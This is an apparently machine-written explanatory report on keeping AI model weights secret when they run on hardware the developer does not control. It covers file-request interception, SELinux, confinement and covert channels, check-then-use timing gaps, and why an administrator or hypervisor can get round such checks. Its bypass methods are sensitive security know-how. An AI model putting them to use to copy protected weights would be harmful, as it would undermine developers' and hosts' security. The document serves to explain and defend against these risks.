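# Enforcing access controls to AI model weights on hardware the developer does not control

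## What is protected, and who controls the machine

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models usually keep them on their own servers, and customers send their questions over the internet. But some customers want the model on their own premises, and some products need it inside a phone or a car. The developer then has to install the model on hardware that somebody else owns or operates, and wants that party, the host, to be able to run the model without keeping a copy of it. One way to attempt this is interception, in which software on the machine catches each request to read or write the model's files before the machine carries it out, and allows, denies or changes the request according to a rule. However, the host may be able to change or remove this software.

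### The weights and their size

A language model turns text into numbers, then applies a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. The model's architecture is the order of those operations, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights step by step, at great expense. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a paper on private use of cloud models, points out that the structure of current language models is largely standard and often public, so the developer's secret is the weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model with freely available software.

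Holding back a part of the system other than the weights helps very little. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code that produces its text, because they worried about offensive replies. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the whole chatbot (Shevlane, *Structured Access*, 2022). According to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way of hiding weights in memory, a competitor can reuse a stolen model, train it further or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost. The competitor avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computers that run the model, so "negligible" is a little strong.

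The size of the file in bytes is the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) does this calculation for a model with 70 billion weights.

- At 16 bits per weight: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.
- At 4 bits per weight: 70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB.

Going from 16 bits to 4 rounds each weight more coarsely, which lowers accuracy by roughly 2 to 5 per cent, according to Harvard Edge. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre accelerator (a processor built for this kind of arithmetic), has 80 GB of memory, so the 16-bit version has to be split over at least two of them, while the 4-bit version fits on one. Running the model takes more memory than the file alone, because each conversation needs working space. Lenovo's server sizing guide adds 20 per cent as a rule of thumb, which gives 168 GB for the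 16-bit version.

These files are small by ordinary storage standards. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, 140 GB takes about 19 minutes to transfer and 35 GB takes less than five. A developer can slow theft from its own data centre by limiting outgoing traffic, but that limit gives little protection on a machine whose owner can copy the files to a portable disk.

### Where the weights are in plaintext

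A careful developer encrypts the weights before sending them. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that keeps the weights encrypted, so a user who copies the file cannot load the model without the key. The weights can stay encrypted both during the download and on disk.

To run the model, a program on the host's machine has to obtain the key and decrypt the weights, because an ordinary processor must multiply by their actual values. The plaintext weights usually go into main memory first, then across an internal connection into the accelerator's own memory. They stay there for as long as the service runs because, as *CloakLM* notes, the service uses the same unchanged weights for millions of requests. Some installations also leave plaintext weights on disk, because the installer decrypts the file once and stores the result. Full-disk encryption protects those weights if somebody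 removes the disk, but while the machine is running, the operating system decrypts them for any program with permission to read them.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* distinguishes theft at rest, when an attacker takes stored files and keys, from theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds the decrypted weights. File encryption protects only against theft at rest. To protect weights at runtime, Microsoft recommends confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments (parts of a processor whose memory the hardware closes to the operating system and its administrator). Microsoft warns that a privileged host may be able to read the decrypted weights unless confidential computing covers their entire path, including the accelerator.

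Phones and laptops may not hold all of a model's weights in main memory at once. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion weights, too many to fit comfortably in a phone's main memory. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) describes how the whole model stays in flash storage while the device loads only the portions a given prompt needs. A single snapshot of main memory would therefore capture only a fraction of the weights, although the complete set is on the same device.

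### Why developers ship weights at all

The most common reason customers run models on their own hardware is that they can't send their data elsewhere. Akbank, a Turkish bank, must keep its systems and data in Turkey under local rules, and many Brazilian law firms need to keep client files in their own data centres, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Hospitals are in a similar position. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) reports that University Hospital Bonn runs a language model on its own servers for more than 10,000 employees. Anyone can download that model's weights, so the hospital has to protect its patient records but not the model. Weights need protection when a customer wants to run a closed model on its own servers.

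Microsoft adds cost, latency (the delay before an answer arrives) and disconnected operation to the list. Shevlane gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot count on an internet connection, so developers may have to install the model locally even if they would prefer not to. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that equipment on customers' premises accounted for 15.9 per cent of world spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. That figure includes machines running open-weight models, so it overstates the share spent on machines that hold secret weights.

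Leading developers long stayed out of this market. When Google announced in 2025 that it would offer Gemini on customers' premises, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called it the first proprietary frontier model available that way and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI offered nothing comparable for their latest models. This had changed by the end of 2026, and the arrangements on sale divide control of the machine in quite different ways.

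Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering Anthropic's Claude models inside customers' own data centres in December 2026. The customer supplies floor space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) states that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements and that its Nitro v7 hardware gives operators no access to the accelerators. These are Amazon's own claims, and they mostly concern the privacy of customers' prompts. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available through the same service.

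Google Cloud sells Gemini to run on Nvidia systems that the customer can own. Customers buy these systems from Google or other suppliers, in sizes from one server to hundreds of racks, and Google's management software runs the installation. They can choose an air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks. This version satisfies the strictest secrecy rules, but it also prevents Google from monitoring the machine or sending it a command to stop.

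Apple ships its model to consumers. The 20-billion-weight version runs on the iPhone 17 Pro and iPhone Air, according to MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026), and Simon studied it on a Mac. Apple has no negotiated contract with the members of the public who host the model, only a software licence that forbids reverse engineering. Legal controls like this one restrain people who intend to comply, such as Simon, who respected the licence and opened no model file.

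### The ladder of control

"Access to the machine" can mean very different powers. The table lists them from the weakest to those closest to the hardware, for a machine that is not using a trusted execution environment.

| Level | What the person controls | What that opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Programs and files that the account's permissions cover | The model's answers; the weight file only if its permissions are loose |
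| Administrator (root on Linux) | Any software or setting of the operating system | Every file on the disk, and normally the memory of running programs |
| Kernel | The core of the operating system, through which programs reach files, memory and devices | Plaintext weights in main memory and on their way to the accelerator; the answers other programs get when they ask for a file |
| Hypervisor | Software beneath the operating system, which can observe and alter what that system sees | The memory of the entire operating system, kernel included |
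| Firmware | Software built into the machine's components, some of which runs before anything else starts | The choice of which hypervisor or operating system starts, and the behaviour of individual devices |
| Physical possession | Disks, memory, wiring and power supply | Stored data, signals between components, and the chance to replace parts |

Software that intercepts file requests also runs at one of these levels, often in the kernel, and can reliably stop only people confined to the levels above it. Some of the danger comes from components that few people would think of as security software. Microsoft points to accelerator drivers, which commonly run with kernel privileges, and to direct memory access, which lets a device read main memory without going through the central processor.

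Someone can hold one level of control over a machine without holding all the levels below it. An AWS customer has physical possession of machines on which AWS keeps the administrator's account. An iPhone's owner has the device and an ordinary user's powers, but Apple withholds the levels between. A Mac's owner can be its administrator and can also switch off the system protection that Apple adds on top, a step Simon deliberately avoided. A company that buys a plain server and installs a model under licence holds every level. Specifying which of these machines is meant resolves much of the disagreement over whether weights are safe on customer hardware.

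### Who might take the copy

A defence needs a threat model, which states the attackers and powers it is meant to withstand. For weights on somebody else's machine, the threat model should cover at least four people.

The honest but careless host does not want a copy of the weights but may let others take one. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a decoy server built to record attacks on exposed language models. It imitates Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, whose management interface can list the installed models and transfer their weights to a remote store. If a host leaves such an interface reachable from the internet, strangers can use those functions. An open-weight model's weights are already public, but the same mistake with a closed model would let strangers copy secret weights. Interception suits this host, who will install it as instructed and leave it running.

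A dishonest employee of the host may have an administrator's account or the keys to the server room, and a reason to sell the weights. The employer, like the developer, wants to prevent this. It can supplement the technical controls by dividing powers among several people, keeping logs that no single administrator can erase, and dismissing or suing the culprit.

An outside intruder usually starts with few privileges, often those of an ordinary user, and has to work up to an administrator's. Getting past each barrier takes time and risks discovery. The host wants to remove the intruder as much as the developer does.

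A host that wants a copy of the weights is a different sort of opponent. It may be a company tired of paying fees, a competitor posing as a customer, or a state that has its own uses for the model. Such a host already controls every level of the machine that the arrangement leaves to it. It can work for months without anyone raising an alarm, can buy a second machine to practise on, and needs to succeed only once. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes an executive of the security company Opaque, who says that most confidential AI guards the customer, whereas his firm's product "protects the model from the customer". Pogorelec notes that without a mechanism of this kind, a developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract once the weights have left its data centre.

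### Access, copying and use

"Protecting the model" often refers to three different aims. Access control determines which people and programs may open the weights. Copy control determines whether someone with access can make a copy and take it away. Use control determines what the running model does and for whom, including how many questions it answers, on which subjects, and until what date.

Interception primarily controls access. A rule might let the program that runs the model read the weights and refuse everyone else. This prevents copying only as long as the permitted program is the sole route to the plaintext, and the administrator's row in the table already lists other routes. Control of use depends in turn on control of copying, because a copy on another machine runs without the limits. Shevlane built his analysis on this dependence. He separated "use controls" from "modification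 and reproduction controls", and argued that developers need modification and reproduction controls because a user who can alter or rebuild the system can remove the use controls. File permissions cannot prevent one form of reproduction, in which a user trains a new model on the old one's answers. Users can also do this when the model runs on the developer's own servers, though there the developer can count the queries.

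Shevlane used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model without giving them the information needed to recreate it. He thought cloud services were the natural place for it and called attempting it on locally deployed systems an "uphill struggle", because a developer has less control over software running on the user's own computer. The developer cannot directly monitor what the user does and finds it much harder to withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Licence keys with an expiry date can restore some of this control, though he considered them less secure than the cloud equivalent. Information also passes easily from one recipient to the next, so a copy that leaks from one customer can keep spreading.

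He based his judgement on who controls the machine and supported it with a short survey of the protective methods published at the time. He did not test those methods, and he wrote before the leading developers began selling their models for use on customers' premises. He did not claim that local protection was hopeless. He mentioned hardware that the user cannot easily get into, as in a self-driving car, and saw the cases where the cloud is unavailable as a reason for more technical work on protecting models locally.

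## How software intercepts read and write requests for weights

Programs on a modern computer read the disk by sending requests to the kernel. Each request passes through several layers of software before it reaches the disk. Interception software occupies one of these layers, and its position determines how much information it has about a request and which requests never reach it.

### The path of one request

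An inference server, the program that runs the model and answers users' questions, might open its weight file by calling a function in a shared library, such as the standard C library. A security tool can substitute its own version of that library and check each file name before passing the call on. In *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, Jain and Sekar (2000) found this method easy to implement and very efficient, but unsuitable for security because a program can avoid the check by calling the kernel directly.

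The library turns the request into a system call, which hands control from the program to the kernel. A filter at this point receives every system call, whichever library the program used. Linux's standard filter, seccomp, can examine the type of call and the numbers passed with it. But an open request passes the memory address of the file name, and seccomp does not read the name stored there. It can therefore stop a program from opening any more files or making network connections, but it can't block only the weight file.

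Other tools at the same boundary do read the name. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes one called Janus, which Garfinkel helped build to confine untrusted programs. When a confined program asks to open a file, a small module in the kernel pauses the program and notifies a separate policy process. The policy process fetches the details of the call and decides whether to allow it. The kernel then either resumes the call or returns an error to the program.

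Once a request passes the boundary, the kernel's file layer looks up the name, follows any links and finds the file. Linux has hooks here and elsewhere in the kernel, called Linux Security Modules, that let an added module refuse an operation. Separate hooks cover opening a file, mapping it into memory and inspecting another process. The best-known module, SELinux, labels every process and file and compares the labels with a policy. It decides based on the file the kernel found, not the name the program supplied. SELinux refuses any request that no rule allows, according to Red Hat's *Using SELinux*.

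Windows provides a similar position for file-system filter drivers, which receive a request before the file system does and can examine the result on its way back. Antivirus scanners and encryption products commonly work this way. A filter driver can learn which process made the request, which file it concerns and which bytes it covers, and can also change the data. (Sony's copy-protected music CDs installed a filter driver too.)

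Next, the file system finds the disk blocks that hold the data. An encrypting file system decrypts the data at this stage. Like full-disk encryption, it treats all permitted programs the same. Further down, the disk driver handles only block numbers and cannot distinguish a weight file from a log. Some backup tools read blocks directly, bypassing every file check above, but they get only ciphertext if the file system encrypted the weights.

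For a large model, the server then passes the weights to the accelerator's driver, which can identify the process that sent them and the computation it requested. File rules don't apply to this exchange, and restricting system calls is also difficult at this stage. Llamafile, a program that runs open-weight models, can restrict its own system calls. But according to Mozilla.ai's *Security* documentation page, it skips these restrictions entirely when it uses a graphics processor, because the drivers need access to devices that none of its permission sets covers. The same page calls this the common case in production.

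### A rule and five requests

An interception rule can be written over three facts: which program is asking, what operation it wants, and on which object. In pseudocode:

```
ALLOWED = { (inference-server, open-for-reading),
            (inference-server, map-read-only) }

decide(program, operation, object):
    if object.label is not "weights":
        return ordinary_permissions(program, operation, object)
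    if program.signature is valid
       and (program.identity, operation) is in ALLOWED:
        return ALLOW
    record the refusal
    return DENY
```

The program's file name is poor proof of its identity, since anyone can give another program the same name. A cryptographic signature is better because the kernel can use it to check that the code has not changed since the developer signed it. However, signatures have to cover all the code that runs. If the server is a Python script, the program the kernel checks is the Python interpreter, and a valid signature on the interpreter does not show that the script is unchanged. Similarly, a signature on the server program does not cover separate libraries that it loads after it starts.

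The table applies the rule to the 140 GB file of a model with 70 billion weights.

| Event | What the kernel receives | Result under the file rule | Further check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signed inference server opens the weights | A request to open for reading, from an approved program | Allowed | None at this point |
| A user tries to copy the file | A request to open for reading, from the copying program | Denied | None |
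| A backup agent reads the file | A request to open for reading, often from a program with administrative access | Denied, unless the host adds an exception | A rule on the disk device, if the agent reads blocks |
| The server writes a log | A request to write to a different file | Outside the rule, so ordinary permissions apply | A rule on where data from the weights may go |
| A debugger asks for the server's memory | A request to inspect another process | Outside the rule, because no file is involved | A rule on inspecting processes |

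In the first row, a server that reads the file in pieces of one mebibyte makes about 134,000 read calls, and an interceptor could check each of them. Many inference programs instead map the file, which means that the kernel loads its contents into memory as the program needs them. At the usual page size of 4 KB, the 140 GB file takes up about 34 million pages, and the program can access them all without making a read call. An interceptor that checks only read calls would miss this access, so the rule has to apply when the server opens or maps the file. Withdrawing permission later does not remove weights that the server has already loaded.

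A file rule works best in the second row. Ordinary copying has to open the original for reading, so the rule can block it without any test for copying. The backup agent makes the same kind of request for a legitimate purpose, so the host must either refuse it or make an exception. If the host refuses, it must fetch the weights again after a disk failure, which is a minor inconvenience over a fast connection but may require a new physical delivery to an air-gapped site. If it makes an exception, the backup store holds a second copy that the rule doesn't cover. An interceptor can avoid this choice by allowing both the agent and the server to read the file, but returning ciphertext to the agent and plaintext to the server.

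A standard installation of SELinux does not include this rule. Its default policy confines particular services but leaves users' own processes largely unrestricted, according to *SELinux* on blog.hofstede.it. The developer would have to define a label for the weights and also restrict the machine's users. Red Hat's guide describes confined user accounts that, by default, cannot run the usual commands for gaining administrator privileges.

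ADMIN Magazine's *Securing AI model deployments with SELinux* (2025) describes a test of this kind of protection on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, installed behind a web interface on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. The testers simulated four attacks: changing the model file, running unauthorised workloads, stealing files and tampering with directories. They ran the attacks first in SELinux's permissive mode, which leaves only ordinary file permissions in force, and then in enforcing mode, which also applies SELinux's policy. Comparing the two modes isolates what the labels add. The article presents SELinux as robust protection beyond ordinary permissions.

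The four attacks suited SELinux because they all involve requests it is designed to check. None of them involved a debugger reading the server's memory or an approved server leaking what it had read. One of the file labels in the test policy, `public_content_t`, normally marks content that several network services may read, so a developer with secret weights would want a separate label. The small size of ResNet-18 matters less, because checking a label takes the same work for a file of any size.

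SELinux also helps when an attacker takes over another program on the machine. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* describes a web server with a flaw that lets outsiders request any file on the disk. SELinux blocks those requests, even though they come from a legitimate program, because the policy does not give the web server access to those files. On a machine that holds a model, the same rule would stop a hijacked web server from reading the weights.

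### Why controlling reads is not enough

The signed server in the example has all 140 GB of weights in memory and permission to write a log, and the rule does not prevent it from writing the weights into that log. The developer presumably did not write the server to do this, but an intruder may take control of it through a bug, or the host may have added a component of its own.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program and gives it confidential data. The customer can limit which data the program reads, but also needs to stop the program from passing that data to its owner. Lampson called preventing this leak the confinement problem. With model weights, the secret belongs to the developer, and the host must not receive it. Lampson mentioned that a proprietary program needs protection from its customer, but left that outside the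 scope of his note. His analysis of leaks still applies because it concerns what a program can do with data after reading it, whoever owns the data.

"A Note on the Confinement Problem" lists ways a program could leak a user's data to the program's owner. The program could keep the data in memory until the owner calls it, write it to a permanent file, write it to a temporary file that the owner can read, or send it in a message. It could also encode data in the bill for its services. It could open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by checking whether the files are locked, or vary its load on the machine while another program measures the effect on performance. The paper calls the bill a legitimate channel, because the owner must receive it, and uses "covert channels" for routes not designed for communication, such as the load on the system.

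His first remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He found this impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. His second rule was that any program called by a confined program must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The operating system has to be trusted, which is awkward for a developer whose weights run on an operating system that the host administers.

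A common way to enforce confinement is a flow rule that forbids moving data to a less protected place. Each object has a level of protection, and a program takes on the highest level of any object it has read.

```
after a program reads an object:
    program.level = max(program.level, object.level)

before a program writes to an object:
    allow only if object.level >= program.level
```

If the weights have level 2 and the host's ordinary logs have level 1, opening the weights raises the server to level 2, and the kernel then blocks it from writing to those logs without inspecting what it writes. Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, proposed a way to prove that an operating system enforces this kind of restriction, so that borrowed programs cannot write to storage in violation of a formally stated policy. He treated covert channels separately because they do not depend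 on writing to storage.

The flow rule makes the server hard to operate. Logs from the server become as secret as the weights, so the host's support staff cannot read them when something fails. Backups of anything the server writes must go to storage at the same level. A crash normally produces a dump, a file of the program's memory, which here would include weights, so the host must either disable dumps or keep them from the engineers who need them. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the server from answering questions, since every answer depends on the weights. Answers therefore need an exception, as does any log that staff need to read. Red Hat's *What is SELinux* describes multilevel security, SELinux's version of such a policy, as complicated and typically used only by government organisations.

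An easier approach, which Lampson also suggested, is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. This works for weights because they are so large. If the host permits the server 100 MB of logs a day, a hijacked server that filled the allowance with weights would need 1,400 days to export the 140 GB file, or 350 days for the 35 GB version at 4 bits per weight. Requiring a fixed format for each record would slow the export further. Lampson estimated that a suitable restriction on the form of bills would leave room for only a few bits or tens of bits.

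An encryption key is so much smaller than the weights that a leak too slow for the weights can be fast enough for the key. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, measured one such leak on the Neural Engine, the accelerator for AI models in iPhones and recent Macs. Two processes ran on a Mac with an M1 chip, and the first process's typical wait for the engine rose from about 150 to 355 microseconds when the second kept it busy. The second process could therefore signal to the first by alternately using the engine and pausing. A 16-bit test message arrived with 14 bits correct, and Bryngelson estimated a practical capacity of 20 to 50 bits per second. At 50 bits per second, sending 140 GB would take about 700 years, while sending a 256-bit key would take about five seconds. A developer can ignore such channels when protecting the weights themselves, but needs to account for them in a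 program that holds the key.

The restrictions in llamafile are a partial and more convenient form of confinement. By default, its server on Linux can accept connections but not start them, and it cannot write files or launch programs. It can still read any file it could read before. An optional setting limits reading to the directories that hold the weights and a few other necessary places, though other files in those directories remain readable. On file systems that do not support this limit, llamafile logs this and runs without it. Some features also relax the other restrictions, because a server that spreads its work over several machines or lets the model use outside tools has to start its own connections. The restrictions are meant to protect the host from a compromised server, and the host can switch them off, so they give the developer no assurance against the host.

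### Thistle's guarded buffer and Apple's driver check

Thistle, a company that makes security software for embedded devices, has published a design for decrypting a model on a device and controlling which programs can read it. The design uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that runs a small trusted system beside the ordinary one. A loader passes the encrypted file to a program inside TrustZone. That program holds the key, decrypts the file, and writes the plaintext to a memory buffer guarded by a kernel module. When an inference program tries to map the buffer, the module checks whether the program has a valid signature. If it does, the module grants read-only access; otherwise, it refuses. The inference program treats the buffer as an ordinary file, so its code for loading models needs little change.

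The loader never holds plaintext, the key stays inside TrustZone, and no plaintext file exists for a user to copy. Thistle's *Securing AI Model* also describes a simpler procedure, in which a command decrypts the model to an ordinary file in a temporary directory and the application loads it from there. Anyone with permission to read that file can copy it, so the guarded buffer protects the model better.

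The module gives the signed program read-only access, which stops it from altering the weights but not from copying them out of the buffer. Carelessly signing a program, such as a general-purpose tool that can read any file it is given, would open the buffer to anyone who can run it. TrustZone protects the key and the decryption, but the decrypted weights end up in memory that the ordinary kernel manages. Thistle says a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check unless the rest of the platform is locked down. Thistle labels its code example "hypothetical usage", so the design shows how the parts fit together but not how well they resist attack.

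Apple ships a driver on every iPhone and every recent Mac that controls access to the accelerator, called the Neural Engine, instead of to a file. Bryngelson worked out how the driver's check operates by decompiling Apple's software and taking measurements on two chips. When a program tries to open the Neural Engine, the driver looks for an entitlement, a permission that Apple attaches to a program when signing it. On the M1, only two programs have this entitlement: a system service that acts as a broker, and its counterpart for each user. All other programs have to go through the broker, which does its own permission checks. Some system services can submit work directly for speed, but the broker still opens the device for them.

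The driver makes three further checks before a compiled model reaches the engine. It verifies a signature over the compiled program. It checks that the system trusts the file on disk and that the copy in memory came from that file, so that nobody can swap the contents after approval. It also compares the identity of the requesting program with that of the program that loaded the model, so that one application cannot attach to another's model. The firmware on the engine checks only that the compiled program is well formed and leaves the other checks to the driver.

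These checks control what runs on the engine and keep applications apart. Bryngelson's tests support the separation between applications. Three processes ran different models at the same time, and all 9,000 outputs matched the expected results, with no sign of another process's data. But the checks do not reserve the engine for approved developers, because an ordinary program can give the broker a model in an intermediate form, and the broker will compile and sign it. Bryngelson reached the engine this way without special permission. The checks also do not show that Apple's weights are safe from the device's owner, since the files and main memory are separate routes to the weights.

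Apple's design also makes debugging harder. The engine has 24 performance counters that could show whether a given step is waiting for data or limited by computation. On the newer M5 chip, the model runs inside an isolated component, and the system withholds the counters' values from programs without the right entitlement. Engineers outside Apple can still measure the engine's total energy use and memory traffic on the M1, but they cannot break these totals down by step.

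### Missed paths and the gap between check and use

Interception can fail even when nobody on the machine has administrative access. In 1972 James Anderson set out three requirements for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access against a policy: it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test. Watson (2007) argued in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* that tools that intercept system calls only seem to meet these requirements, even though they run inside the kernel and every call passes through them.

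Interception can miss routes to data that the tool's designers did not consider. Garfinkel found several while building Janus. Unix systems let one process pass an open file to another, so a program can obtain a file without requesting to open it. A program that is barred from creating files can still make the kernel create one by crashing and leaving a dump. A program can also have a helper service fetch data, and the interceptor then receives a legitimate request from the helper. On a machine with a model, the helper could be a management interface that sends installed weights to a remote store, like the interface that *OllamaDrama*'s decoy server imitates.

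Such omissions are hard to find by inspection. Janus kept its own record of what kind of network connection each process had open, but its designers forgot one of the system calls that can change the connection. A malicious program could use that call to obtain a connection that the policy forbade. Other people reviewed the code, but the mistake remained for several years and was found only during a rewrite. Garfinkel concluded that an interceptor should get such facts from the kernel instead of keeping a copy that may become wrong.

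Another weakness is the delay between checking a request and carrying it out. Suppose a policy lets a program open a settings file but not the weights. The interceptor reads the requested name from the program's memory, finds the settings file and approves the request. The kernel then reads the name again to carry out the request. If another part of the program has changed the name in the meantime, the kernel opens the weights, even though the interceptor approved only the settings file. A similar problem occurs if the name stays the same but somebody redirects a link on the disk between the check and the opening, so that the name leads to a different file.

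Watson exploited such gaps in all three interception systems he tested: GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. He tried some of GSWTK's ready-made interception modules and inspected the rest, and found that 16 of the 23 had at least one vulnerability. The gaps in GSWTK often lasted 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or two to five millionths of a second on his 3.2 GHz machine. Systrace, which consults a separate process before deciding, left gaps of more than 100,000 cycles. His attacks succeeded every time on both systems. They did not require several processors. On a single-processor machine, an attacker could cause the kernel to wait for the disk halfway through a request and make the change during the wait.

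Some attacks also caused the interceptor to log one action while the kernel performed another, so a developer who relied on the host's logs to detect theft could miss it. One GSWTK module encrypted certain files as programs wrote them, but the gap between the two readings let unencrypted data through. The modules that were not vulnerable relied on facts that a program could not change between the readings, such as the system call number or the kernel's own record of the process's privileges.

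Janus handled the changing name by copying it into the kernel once and using that copy for both the check and the operation. The code for this took up about a quarter of a kernel module of under 2,000 lines. Garfinkel recommended letting the kernel resolve file names with its own code, because his team's separate version had been wrong. He also proposed a proxy, a trusted process that opens files for the confined program and so leaves it nothing to change. Inference servers normally run many threads, which share memory and can change each other's requests. Janus did not support multithreaded programs, even with these repairs.

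Watson found new problems with other repairs. CerbNG tried to make the memory holding a request read-only during the call, but its protection had gaps too, and the method can disrupt legitimate programs that keep other data in the same part of memory. Copying the request once prevents the name from being changed, but what the name refers to can still change. Watson favoured putting the checks inside the kernel's own operations, where the kernel can lock an object from the moment of the check until it has finished using it. SELinux and the other Linux Security Modules do this. He cautioned that this does not remove every timing fault, though it lets designers avoid the ones inherent in intercepting system calls. Apple addresses the same kind of gap in an accelerator driver by checking that a model in memory still matches its file.

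A developer protecting weights on Linux today can use these built-in hooks and avoid most of the problems that Garfinkel and Watson found. Those problems persist for tools that work at the system-call boundary. *System Call Interposition Without Compromise*, by Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues, reports that the interfaces operating systems provide for intercepting calls can severely slow programs that make many of them. Faster methods rewrite the program's own instructions so that each call goes to the interceptor, but they may fail to find every such instruction, and calls made through the missed ones bypass the interceptor. As recently as 2025, *Clair Obscur*, by Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, catalogued pitfalls of this kind and proposed a new interceptor, K23. An inference server probably needs the faster methods less than most programs do, because it spends most of its time on arithmetic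 once it has loaded the weights.

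## Why an administrator can defeat the interception: the theoretical argument

Placing the checks better can eliminate most of the missed paths and timing gaps that Garfinkel and Watson found. But the checks still run inside an operating system, and the host usually administers that system on a customer's own server.

### Anderson's three conditions

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger he had in mind was a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the operating system. His defence was the reference monitor, and he gave a reason for each of its three conditions:

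- It must be tamper-proof, because checks that an attacker can alter are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the checks, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no way to know that it works in every case.

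Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but lifted this restriction while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system therefore counted as part of the monitor, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The Linux kernel now has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one machine runs only part of it.

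An administrator can break the first two conditions. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, wrote that nobody can guarantee the monitor's integrity if someone can alter it "either programatically or manually", and that the checks must cover the operating system itself. An administrator normally has the authority to alter the monitor and exempt programs from it. The monitor's designers decide its size, but every exempt program adds to the code that somebody has to verify.

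Anderson assumed that physical security and reliable identification of users were already in place, and he did not claim that a reference monitor would stop the people who run the machine. The Air Force could meet both conditions for its own computers. When a developer installs weights on a customer's server, whoever guards the machine may also be the one who wants to copy them.

### Four ways round the monitor

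An administrator can change the policy, for example by adding a copying program to the list of programs that may read the weights, or by switching the checks from blocking requests to only logging them, as SELinux's permissive mode does. The monitor then allows the copy even though it is working correctly.

An administrator can also replace the interception code. This code usually runs in the kernel or in a module that the kernel loads, and an administrator normally chooses both. The administrator can install a version that omits the check on weight files but is otherwise unchanged, so the inference server runs as before.

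An administrator can avoid the file check by reading the inference program's memory after the weights are decrypted. A rule against inspecting other programs would prohibit this, but the administrator can change that rule too.

The host can also run the whole system, including the monitor, on top of a hypervisor. The monitor is unaltered and still checks every request that the operating system receives, but the hypervisor can read memory without making such a request. It can also misreport the system's hardware. In 2026, people used a hypervisor to bypass Denuvo, a copy-protection system for games. Anderson had considered this layer a good place for the monitor, in a control program that runs several operating systems on one computer. That works when a trusted party chooses the lowest layer of software, but on a customer's server the host may choose it.

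Microsoft takes a similar view of administrators in its criteria for deciding which reported Windows flaws to repair. It intends to repair flaws that let ordinary programs tamper with the kernel, but it does not treat the separation between an administrator and the main Windows kernel as a security boundary. According to the criteria, administrators can disable security features and uninstall security updates. The Shielded Virtual Machines feature helps protect a virtual machine's secrets from malicious administrators of the computer it runs on. Under the same criteria, Microsoft does not by default issue security updates for flaws in this feature, because it depends on administrators being unable to compromise the kernel.

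### The plaintext argument

A more general argument does not depend on any particular operating system:

1. To compute the model's answers, a machine needs the weights in plaintext.
2. The host controls the machine that does the computing.
3. Therefore, the host can reach the plaintext weights.

The conclusion follows only if the host controls a place where the plaintext exists, such as main memory, the accelerator's memory or the connection between them. One such place is enough if the whole model passes through it.

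The argument still holds if the developer encrypts the file, because the machine has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. The developer then has to hide a 32-byte key instead of a 140 GB file. If the developer puts the key inside the inference program, the host can search the program for it. If the developer encrypts the key with a second key, the machine needs the second key too. The program could instead fetch the key from the developer's server each time it starts. This lets the developer refuse later requests, but each key it does send arrives in memory that the host controls. A security chip can keep the key out of main memory, but the chip or a program still has to produce decrypted weights for the processor, and the host can look for those instead.

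The claim that the host controls the machine is easier to challenge. It is largely false for an iPhone, or for a server that AWS operates on someone else's premises, because the owner of the device or the premises lacks an administrator's powers. On a server that the host administers, the developer can try to remove some of those powers.

### Locking down the platform

Thistle's guarded buffer depends on platform lockdown, a set of restrictions that take effect when the machine starts and apply even to its administrator.

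The restrictions begin with Secure Boot, a feature of the firmware in most modern PCs and servers. Before the operating system starts, the firmware checks each program involved in starting the machine. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware rejects any program that matches a deny list, trusts one that matches an allow list, and treats everything else as untrusted. If a host modifies the kernel, the kernel's signature becomes invalid, so the firmware or the loader will refuse to start it.

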